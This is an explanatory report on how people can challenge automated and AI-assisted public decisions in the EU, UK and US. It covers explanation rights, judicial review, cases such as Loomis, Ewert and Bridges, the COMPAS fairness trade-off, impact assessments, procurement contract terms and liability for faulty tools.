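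In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her tell which of her personal data the company used. A formula alone or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The company must explain even if the calculation is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

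That kind of explanation would have helped Daniel, the defendant whose risk score counted a missed hearing he had not known about. If the court service had told him that one missed hearing instead of two would have lowered his score from five to three, he would have known which fact to check. The explanation would not have shown whether the tool scores young men too high in general.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the data protection authority or the court decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally refused access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the result in advance, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

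CK waited more than five years after the Austrian decision for this answer. The ruling is also limited to solely automated decisions, which under SCHUFA include a score on which someone else draws strongly. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an official takes on the basis of an AI output.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Decisions with such an effect, based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III |
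| What the person can ask for | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data | The deployer |
| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | No right for critical infrastructure systems, or where EU or national law makes an exception |

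Under Article 86, the person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still use the GDPR. A French claimant would need Article 86 if an official had read her file and then followed the score. She probably could not rely on it before December 2027, and France could make exceptions that comply with EU law, for example for police systems.

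She would also have to know that she could ask for an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for guidelines requiring deployers to offer explanations without waiting for a request. It also proposes letting people complain to an authority if they do not get one.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, and English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Browne Jacobson notes that fairness can require them in some contexts. In *Savva* (2010), a London council had used a points-based system to help set a disabled woman's care budget. The Court of Appeal held that the council had to explain the figure well enough for her to judge whether it would meet her needs.

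Fairness may sometimes require a public body to disclose the model behind a decision as well as its reasons. In *Eisai* (2008), the Court of Appeal ordered the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service to give the drug company a working copy of its cost model, so that the company could test the model's assumptions. Maxwell and Tomlinson argue that automated systems should in principle be as open as the government's laws and policies. However, Eisai had its own analysts, and a benefit claimant would usually find a short explanation more useful than a working model.

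### Asking for a person to look again

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced, sets out four safeguards for people affected by significant solely automated decisions. The public body must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it

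The Leeds claimant, whose payments the software stopped automatically, could therefore ask what had happened, send in a missing payslip and have an official look at her case. But Article 22C sets no deadline for the official and does not require the office to keep paying her while she waits. It also does not specify that human intervention must be meaningful, although she could hardly contest the decision if the official had no power to change it. Ministers can fill these gaps through regulations that add safeguards, set out when and how a body must provide them, or rule out inadequate ones.

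Section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires the same four safeguards from police and other law enforcement bodies. However, they can withhold all four where this is necessary for one of five reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an inquiry, investigation or legal procedure
- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of a sentence
- to protect public security
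- to safeguard national security
- to protect other people's rights and freedoms

The police must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Suppose software links a man to drug dealing and automatically lists his car for patrols to stop. The police need not tell him about the listing if this would tip him off, but an officer must re-examine it. Section 50C does not specify whether the police must tell him once the need for secrecy has passed.

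Under section 50D, ministers can make regulations that add to the police safeguards and define when a person is meaningfully involved in the reconsideration.

The Bristol claimant has none of these rights if her official was meaningfully involved, so she depends on the office's ordinary internal review. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) reports that internal reviews settle many more benefit, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, and that in some of these areas people who appeal often succeed. These successes could mean that internal reviewers miss many mistakes, but people with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, and they may bring new evidence.

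New evidence is the best reason to ask for a review, because the claimant may be the only person who can tell the reviewer something the tool missed.

### Tribunal or court?

A tribunal hearing a benefit appeal can decide the facts again. If a claimant's payslips show that she declared her income correctly, she can win without knowing how the fraud tool works. An appeal is usually the best route for anyone who has that right, but British benefit law gives no right of appeal against a suspension of payments. The Bristol claimant can only complain or seek judicial review until the office makes a final decision about her entitlement.

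The difference between challenging one result and challenging the tool also explains much of the contrast between two well-known cases about risk scores in criminal justice.

### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the score because the supplier kept the weight of each factor secret.

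The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind his COMPAS score, which came from his own answers and public records. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that:

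- the supplier keeps the method secret
- scores describe groups, not individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its designers did not develop it for sentencing

A judge learns from these warnings that the score may be unreliable, but not how unreliable, so she cannot tell how far to discount it. Loomis's ability to check his answers was also only a partial safeguard, because a tool can give too much weight to a correct answer.

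### Ewert: tools nobody had checked

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The scores could affect his security level and his chances of parole.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The service had known of concerns about its risk assessment tools since 2000 but kept using them without researching whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. To continue using them, it would at least have to do that research, and it might have to stop if the results were bad.

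Ewert did not have to prove that any score was wrong about him, because the service had a duty to take certain steps and had not taken them. His constitutional claims failed because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Loomis had no comparable statute and relied on the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He also wanted a new sentence, so the judge's statement that the score had made no difference badly damaged his case. Such a statement would not have mattered to Ewert, who wanted a ruling on the tools themselves.

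A statutory duty to check a tool's accuracy helps challengers, because the authority has to show what it did to check. UK data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, but it is less clear that this covers predictions. An authority can argue that a score labelled as an estimate is an accurate record of that estimate.

### What American courts have required since Loomis

American courts have no single rule on disclosure. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeal court held that a judge had acted unfairly by using a risk assessment while refusing to let the defendant see all of it. The ruling went somewhat further than the one in *Loomis*, where the defendant had seen his report, but it did not give Walls access to the software.

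Defendants have had more success with software that produces evidence of guilt. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, under a protective order to keep the code confidential. However, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele results although the defence had not seen the code. It relied partly on published studies that had tested the program.

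Such studies can show how often a program is right in the conditions tested, but reading the code can reveal faults the studies miss. In 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered the disclosure of another DNA program's code, and a defence expert then found that the program discarded some data in a way its makers had not disclosed.

A court can also protect people without making a company reveal its secrets. Houston's school district rated teachers with scores that a company calculated by a secret method, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no way to check their scores. He noted that the district could stop basing dismissals on the scores and leave the company's method secret. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

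To address this problem, Idaho passed a law in 2019 that requires anyone who builds or uses a pretrial risk tool to open the information behind it to public inspection, and bars them from claiming trade secrecy. Defendants may also see the data and calculations behind their own scores. Under that rule, Daniel's lawyer would have found the missed hearing much sooner.

### Obstacles in judicial review

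In England and Wales, a person must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at most. If a claimant learns of a decision on 1 March and immediately asks for her data, the office that holds it may take the longest time allowed and not send it until 1 June, after the deadline has passed. The court can extend the deadline, but she cannot count on this. If she applies before the data arrives, she may lack the evidence to get permission for a full hearing, and she may have to pay the other side's costs if she loses.

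Courts seldom order public bodies to hand over documents in judicial review. They rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning fully. This works reasonably well if the body's lawyers know that a tool was involved and what it did, but claimants can't learn the tool's error rate this way if nobody has calculated it. The Public Law Project is now researching what information people need to bring these cases, and at what stage.

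Courts also leave little room for expert evidence, admitting it only when they reasonably need it to decide the legal question. In *Thompson and Carlo*, Holgate and Farbey excluded the claimants' expert modelling and much of a campaigner's evidence as irrelevant or as opinion. Expert evidence should be more useful when a claimant argues that an authority failed to inquire into a tool's reliability, because the court then has to know what an inquiry would have found.

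Judges are especially reluctant to overrule officials on the design of large systems. Two cases about Universal Credit show how much this reluctance can matter, although both concerned fixed rules and not AI. In *Johnson* (2020), the software sometimes counted two of a mother's monthly salaries in one assessment period because a weekend or bank holiday had moved her payday, so her benefit swung sharply from month to month. The Court of Appeal held that it was irrational not to fix this specific problem.

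In *Pantellerisco* (2021), a woman paid every four weeks appeared to earn too little in most months to escape the benefit cap. The same court rejected her claim and, as Sinclair notes, stressed the "extraordinary complexity of designing a system such as universal credit". In *Johnson*, by contrast, the fault was narrow and the department could correct it without redesigning the benefit. Someone challenging an AI tool is probably better off showing a similarly narrow fault, such as counting cancelled hearings as missed ones, than arguing that the whole model is unreasonable.

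The last obstacle is proving that the output affected the result. Sinclair considers it virtually impossible for a claimant to disprove an authority's statement that a human was meaningfully involved, because the authority holds the evidence. Even if a claimant proves that the authority acted unlawfully, courts must generally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. For example, a benefit office could admit that it never asked about a tool's error rate and still win by showing that the claimant's bank statements alone would have led to the suspension.

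A record of what the official decided before seeing the score, like the one Ruth kept in the earlier example, would help here. Otherwise, the court may have only the official's memory, months later, of what she would have done without the score.

### Winning for other people too

A court that quashes a decision usually sends it back to the same public body, which may lawfully reach the same result by a better process. The ruling may not help other people with the same problem. Under Robodebt, the agency lost individual tribunal cases but kept using the method the tribunals had rejected.

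In 2014, after a television programme exposed cheating in English tests for UK visas, the testing company checked its recordings with voice recognition software and human listeners. It classed 97% of about 58,000 tests taken in the UK as invalid or questionable, and the Home Office cancelled or refused thousands of visas. Many students had to fight their cases individually. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that about 3,600 had won appeals, though not always because of the test.

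Some cases help people other than the claimant. After *Johnson*, the government changed the Universal Credit regulations, which helped other people whose paydays moved. A settlement can also end a tool's use, as when the Home Office dropped its visa streaming tool before a hearing, but it leaves no ruling that people can cite to challenge another tool.

Compensating a whole group is harder. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users because data protection law then required proof of the damage each person had suffered. Proving individual damage makes a mass claim over a faulty score expensive, especially if most people lost only small amounts.

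### Regulators, ombudsmen, campaigners and inspectors

Individual rights work best when the mistake is in one person's file, but somebody has to compare many files to find a fault that affects thousands of people slightly.

The ICO has the powers to do this and can demand information from public bodies, but Sinclair argues that it is failing to use these powers. In 2024–25 it issued no enforcement notices, nine reprimands and two fines under data protection law, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. Fines are an imperfect measure, particularly because the ICO prefers not to take money from public services. The lack of enforcement notices, which can order a body to change what it does, is harder to excuse.

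Ombudsmen investigate complaints about poor administration, free of charge. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can recommend that an English council look for other people affected by the same fault, which is useful when a tool has repeated a mistake. But ombudsmen cannot force a public body to accept their recommendations. They may also struggle with the technology. In a thesis on how UK complaint and review bodies deal with automated decisions, Alshehri identifies their lack of expertise as one of three main problems, along with a lack of transparency and gaps in regulation.

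Campaign groups can gather evidence over several years and pick a case that raises the general issue. They also bear much of the financial risk that would deter an individual claimant. But they can't challenge every faulty tool, and if they lose, the authority may gain a ruling that its policy is lawful.

Inspectors can act without a complaint or a claimant. The Dutch justice inspectorate found errors in the reoffending prediction tool OxRec that no individual offender could have been expected to notice. Inspection is therefore the most promising way to find systematic faults, as long as inspectors have the technical staff and see the cases that a tool passed over as well as those it flagged. It does not replace individual rights, because a claimant whose payment has been stopped may need it restored long before an inspector reports.

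### The Law Commission's project

The Law Commission accepts that judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions. In September 2025 it announced a project on public bodies' use of automated decision-making, covering systems with varying degrees of human involvement. In the scoping phase, it will identify the main systems across government and assess how far existing public law helps or hinders their use. It will then look for general solutions and work with particular departments on specific systems.

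The project may recommend a general legal framework, reforms for particular departments or a guide to good practice. These would affect people challenging decisions very differently. A statute could create a right to an explanation when an official relies on a score, whereas a guide would mainly help departments that already wanted to comply. The project still appears to be in its scoping phase in December 2026, and the programme gives no date for recommendations.

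A separate Law Commission project will examine internal reviews by public bodies, including how departments can learn from the appeals they lose. The project could help most claimants more than reforming judicial review would, because few of them reach a court.

Other countries are doing similar work. In April 2026, New Zealand's justice minister asked for a review of automated government decisions, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). In October, Canada's Law Commission of Ontario (2026) published a study of AI in criminal justice with 29 recommendations.

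## What must suppliers and buyers show about fairness, and who answers for errors?

A British public body must take reasonable steps to find out whether its AI tool is biased, and it cannot leave this to the supplier. But no UK law defines how fair the tool has to be. When a tool harms someone, the public body usually pays, and what it can recover from the supplier depends mostly on the contract.

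### What South Wales Police had not checked

Ed Bridges won his case over live facial recognition partly because South Wales Police had never found out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that this failure breached the public sector equality duty. The force had carried out only one equality assessment, in April 2017.

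Paul Roberts, an executive in the NEC group, which makes the software, told the court that NEC had trained it on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He said the exact make-up of the training data was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Mr Bridges, replied that nobody could assess the data for bias without those details. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not help the force, because the force's equality duty was "non-delegable".

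The force also relied on its officers, who checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that these checks did not show whether the software was biased.

Dominic Edgell, a police constable, reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts, and he saw no sign of bias. But he did not know the racial make-up of the crowds, because the system deleted almost every face immediately. In a hypothetical crowd of 99,500 white people and 500 others, the software might wrongly flag 205 white people and three others. White people would then account for about 98.5% of the false alerts, even though the others were about three times as likely to trigger one.

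The duty requires a police force to make reasonable enquiries, and the judges accepted that it "does not require the impossible". Mr Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and nobody proved that it was. A force that found some bias and considered it rigorously could go ahead without breaching this duty, although it might break the separate ban on discrimination. The duty applies even if the force calls the deployment a trial, because a trial is when it most needs the information.

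Maxwell and Tomlinson's *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (2020) treats the case as guidance on whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. This matters because a person walking past a camera cannot test it. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in a British government blog post titled *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), thought the ruling was likely to affect public algorithms generally. The public sector equality duty applies to a benefit office using a fraud model as well as to a police force using a camera.

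The judges asked whether the software had an "unacceptable bias", but they did not have to decide what would be acceptable.

### COMPAS and the two meanings of fair

Edgell's figures show why "fair" needs a definition. Of the alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% for women, partly because two women on the watchlist had faces that resembled many others. The system therefore did not meet the standard that an alert should be equally reliable for both sexes. Fairness could also mean that women who are not on the watchlist should be no more likely to set off an alert than men who are not on it, but this can't be tested because nobody counted the men and women who walked past.

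The same disagreement lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, the American risk tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It called the tool biased because, among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants.

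Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and about 59% of white defendants reoffended. Each side had correct figures and a reasonable idea of fairness.

A tool usually cannot satisfy both ideas when the groups reoffend at different rates. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people flagged reoffend, and the tool does not flag 30% of the people who reoffend.

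| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% (150 ÷ 500) | 7.5% (60 ÷ 800) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in 2017:

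false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (1 − m)

Here b is the share of the group who reoffend (the base rate), p is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same p and m but different b, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or misses every reoffender.

The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, but if 70% of the flagged people still reoffended, the tool could flag only 125 people in group A instead of 500. It would then miss 82.5% of the group's reoffenders, compared with 30% in group B. Setting a different threshold for each race might itself also be unlawful discrimination.

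The base rates may also be unreliable, because they usually come from arrest or charge records. If officers watch group A's streets more closely, some of the gap between 50% and 20% reflects policing rather than behaviour. Better records might narrow the gap, but the rule would still apply to any remaining difference.

The most important measure depends on how officials use the score. When a false positive deprives someone of their freedom, there is a strong case for putting false positive rates first. For a tool used to offer struggling families extra help, missed cases are the greater worry. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that developers can rarely build in both individual fairness (treating similar people alike) and group fairness. She wanted them to explain which they had chosen and how they dealt with the consequences. A public body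 should choose the fairness measure before it invites bids, or each supplier can pick the one that makes its own product look best.

### Assessments before use

UK law requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. For law enforcement, section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the assessment to describe the planned use, the risks to people, and the measures and safeguards to address them. The judges in *Bridges* declared that South Wales Police's assessment did not meet the requirements on risks and measures, because the force's rules left officers too much discretion.

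The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is broader. From 2 December 2027, public bodies must complete one before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. They must state how, how often and for how long they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do. They must also describe the human oversight and their plans for responding if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A benefit office doing this might find that its complaints team has no power to correct a score.

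Neither assessment specifically requires local validation, in which the public body measures the tool's error rates on its own cases. Local validation matters because a tool that works in one place may fail in another. Nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population when a Wisconsin judge consulted Eric Loomis's score. In a simple local validation, the body runs old cases with known outcomes through the tool and counts the mistakes for each group. It must choose the cases carefully because its records may lack outcomes for people it detained or never investigated.

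Small bodies will struggle to get reliable error rates. If a tool wrongly flags 5 of 50 people from a minority group, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. If it wrongly flags 100 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. A council with only 50 usable cases therefore has to pool its data with other councils or admit that it does not know whether the tool is biased. It should not report that it found no bias.

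### The Met's pilot with Palantir

The Metropolitan Police's pilot with Palantir shows how much an assessment can leave unanswered. The force says the software combines data it already holds to identify possible concerns about standards, welfare or culture among its officers and staff. The Nerve reported that the original contract ran from 1 February to 30 April 2026.

Computer Weekly found that the pilot stretched to six months and that the data protection assessment covered data on more than 50,000 staff, some of it sensitive. The Met had not consulted staff or evaluated rival suppliers. Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, an organisation must seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". The Met could have discussed the types of data with staff representatives without revealing the exact warning signs, which it might justifiably keep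 secret to avoid alerting corrupt officers.

The Police Federation, which represents officers, called the approach "automated suspicion", according to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*. It feared that such a tool could mistake heavy workloads, sickness or overtime for signs of wrongdoing. The Met could test this by comparing how often the software wrongly flags disabled officers, some of whom take more sick leave, with how often it wrongly flags other officers.

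The Met told The Nerve that the tool had found evidence of serious misconduct and that three people had been arrested. The arrests suggest that the software can find real wrongdoing, but they do not show how many innocent officers it flagged, the figure an equality assessment would need.

The London mayor's policing office, MOPAC, blocked a long-term contract with Palantir. Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* reports that MOPAC extended the pilot and told the Met to run a new procurement open to a wide range of suppliers. The extra year gives the force time to compare suppliers properly, but it also gives Palantir more experience of the Met's data than any rival will have. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that the argument was still going on in early December 2026, when the London Assembly heard from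 Louis Mosley of Palantir UK and from Liberty, which described low public trust in the Met's use of AI.

Purchasing rules may not catch a free product. Between March 2023 and September 2024, Met officers used Auror, a platform on which shops share theft reports and CCTV footage, although the force had never approved it. Police accounts were free. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) reports that staff actively used 375 accounts and uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026. The Met said its officers had acted in good faith, which is probably true, but the platform still needed an assessment.

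### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

From 2 December 2027, suppliers of the high-risk systems in Annex III must meet several requirements before selling them in the EU. Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is meant for, and they must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must test the system against measures defined in advance, prepare technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs automatically. Their instructions must give the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

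An Italian police force that asked the question South Wales Police never asked would therefore be entitled to a fuller answer. But the Act sets no maximum error rate and does not specify whether ProPublica's or Northpointe's definition of fairness applies. Suppliers also check their own compliance for most Annex III systems. A supplier could publish equal predictive values, omit false positive rates and argue that it had complied.

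Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Someone who learns a year later that a score contributed to a decision could find that the logs no longer exist.

Under Article 25, a public body also takes on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, if a city bought a general chatbot for writing letters and then used it to rank benefit claimants by suspicion of fraud, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce the tests and documentation, although it might know very little about how the chatbot works.

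### What guidance tells public buyers

The EU has voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Their main advantage is that a buyer can enforce a contract itself, without waiting for a regulator or for December 2027. However, they leave liability to the rest of the contract.

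In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, of April 2025, governs federal purchases of AI under tenders issued since October 2025. For high-impact uses, contracts must let agencies regularly monitor the system's performance and risks. Agencies must also protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, and they may not let a supplier train commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. Memorandum M-26-04, of December 2025, requires language models that agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI principles". These principles concern truthfulness and political neutrality, so a model could satisfy them and still summarise some groups' interviews less accurately than others'.

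The UK relies mostly on advice. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) recommend that departments consider bias, explanation and dependence on a supplier before they buy, and the AI Playbook gives similar advice. When MPs and peers asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what powers the Government Digital Service had to enforce such standards across government, he offered to write to them, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

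The Procurement Act 2023 generally requires an authority that signs a contract worth more than £5 million to set and publish at least three performance indicators. A police force could make the false match rate for each ethnic group one of them.

### Contract terms that make oversight possible

Officials can only check what the contract lets them see. Six terms matter most.

| Term | What the supplier should agree to | Why the buyer needs it |
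|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Let the buyer or an independent tester examine the system, in confidence if necessary | To test for bias without relying on the supplier's word |
| Test results by group | Give error rates and sample sizes for each group, at the threshold the buyer will use | To carry out the equality duty |
| Logs | Record each output with its inputs, threshold and software version, and keep the record until appeals are over | To reconstruct a disputed decision |
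| Notice of model changes | Warn the buyer before an update and allow time to test it | To stop old test results from going out of date unnoticed |
| Error reporting | Tell every customer promptly about a fault that any of them finds | To trace and correct past decisions |
| Exit | Return data and records in a usable form and help with the move to another system | To be able to stop using a bad tool |

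It is easy to overlook the need for suppliers to tell police forces about software changes. NEC's executive told the court in *Bridges* that the company typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. Suppose a force tests one version at a threshold of 0.64 and finds few false alerts. If the next version gives everyone slightly higher similarity scores, the same threshold will produce more false alerts than the force found in its tests.

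The other terms are hard to enforce without the exit term. A benefit office that has moved all its case records into one company's system cannot credibly threaten to leave, even if an audit goes badly.

Suppliers often object that such terms would expose trade secrets. Hooper advised the Joint Committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this. In her view, the public needs to know that a public body is using AI, what goes into the system, what it is for and whether anyone has tested the results properly, none of which requires commercial secrets. She also suggested writing human rights requirements into procurement contracts. After *Bridges*, a police force that accepts a supplier's refusal to allow any testing is taking a legal risk.

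### Who pays when the tool is wrong?

The person harmed usually has no contract with the supplier, so they normally claim against the public body. The city of Detroit paid Robert Williams after his wrongful arrest, and the Metropolitan Police paid Shaun Thompson to settle the claim about his stop.

A mistake alone does not guarantee compensation. In England and Wales, an arrest can be lawful if the officer reasonably suspected the person and had good reason to think the arrest necessary, even if the suspicion was wrong. So a man arrested because of a false face match and other misleading evidence may get nothing, even if everybody accepts that he is innocent.

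The harmed person could try to sue the supplier for negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026. Its central conclusion was that English law can generally deal with such harms, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the statement also concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

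Much depends on what counts as "unforeseeable". A company that sells face-matching software to the police can easily foresee a wrongful arrest. The developer of a general language model can more plausibly argue that it could not foresee a particular office using the model to summarise asylum interviews. The statement covers only private law and does not bind courts. It will also still be hard to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its developer may not fully understand.

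SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the taskforce expects public bodies and their suppliers to keep dividing the risk mainly by contract, through warranties, indemnities and limits on liability. One company may supply the data, another the model and a third the finished product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that it can be hard to establish which of them controlled or influenced the output.

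The invented case of Daniel shows how the cause of an error affects who should be held responsible. The mistake was in the court's records, so the supplier could fairly say that its software had worked. If the software had instead counted one missed hearing twice, the supplier would have been at fault. If the score was accurate but the court service had set the threshold for "high" too low, the court service would have been responsible. Nobody could tell these faults apart without logs.

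A limit on the supplier's liability can leave most of the loss with the public. Suppose a council pays £200,000 for a fraud tool, and a fault wrongly stops payments to 1,500 people. Correcting the errors costs £900,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the price, the council must pay the other £700,000, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. English courts can strike down some unreasonable limits in a supplier's standard terms, but a council cannot rely on that when it plans its budget.

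The law firm Ashurst (2026) notes that the EU has scrapped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make claims easier. A new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, not for a lost benefit or the loss of liberty itself.

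### The Joint Committee's case for a new law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. It argued that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks, so responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent the harm.

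The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in its summary of findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop an unacceptably risky one. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it.

The committee made 20 formal recommendations. Its proposed AI Bill would require due diligence from everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. Their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or used them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee regards the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for those duties and would ban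 some uses, including software that infers people's emotions. A single statutory regulator would set codes of practice and penalise those who broke the rules.

A second parliamentary committee has since reached a similar view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is mainly about the safety of the most advanced AI, but it lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework and suggests that developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm.

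### How industry and government answer

Microsoft and Meta gave evidence to the Joint Committee in February 2026, before it reported. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said accountability should lie "where there's meaningful control", and that this could be with the model's developer, the deployer or a malicious user. Rob Sherman of Meta agreed that courts would probably have to examine "multiple players". Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* notes that neither company proposed a specific legal framework.

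Narayan told the committee the same day that existing law on data protection, equality and human rights applies to AI as to any other technology. Regulators mostly check compliance after a product is released, and people who suffer loss can seek compensation through contract law or tort law (the law of civil wrongs). He acknowledged concern that regulators might not keep up with the scale of possible harm. He also said he had not seen a single analysis of gaps in AI regulation across the whole of government.

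In June 2026 the government repeated in the House of Lords that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Privacy International notes that the mid-November deadline for the government's reply to the Joint Committee passed without any commitments.

There is a good argument for regulating at the point of use. NEC could not have known where South Wales Police would put its cameras, whom the force would put on its watchlist or what threshold it would choose. A law that made the supplier answer for everything might also discourage the police from doing their own checks.

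But this argument does not cover what only the supplier knows or controls, such as the training data, the effect of an update or a fault that another customer has reported. The committee and Microsoft both tie responsibility to the ability to prevent harm, so they disagree less about the principle than it seems. The practical question is whether Parliament should set the supplier's duties in law or leave each buyer to negotiate them. A large department may manage to insist on audit access, but a small council buying a standard product often cannot. A statutory minimum would help the council most, provided that suppliers could not contract out of it.

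### What central police procurement would change

In January 2026 the Home Office proposed a National Police Service that would, among other things, buy technology for all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales.

A single buyer for all 43 forces could demand all six contract terms and refuse suppliers that would not accept them, which a small force can rarely do alone. It could also run one thorough test instead of 43 weak ones. If each force has 50 usable cases from a minority group, none can measure the false positive rate precisely. Together they have 2,150 cases, enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about one percentage point. If one force found a fault, the central buyer could warn the other 42 the same day.

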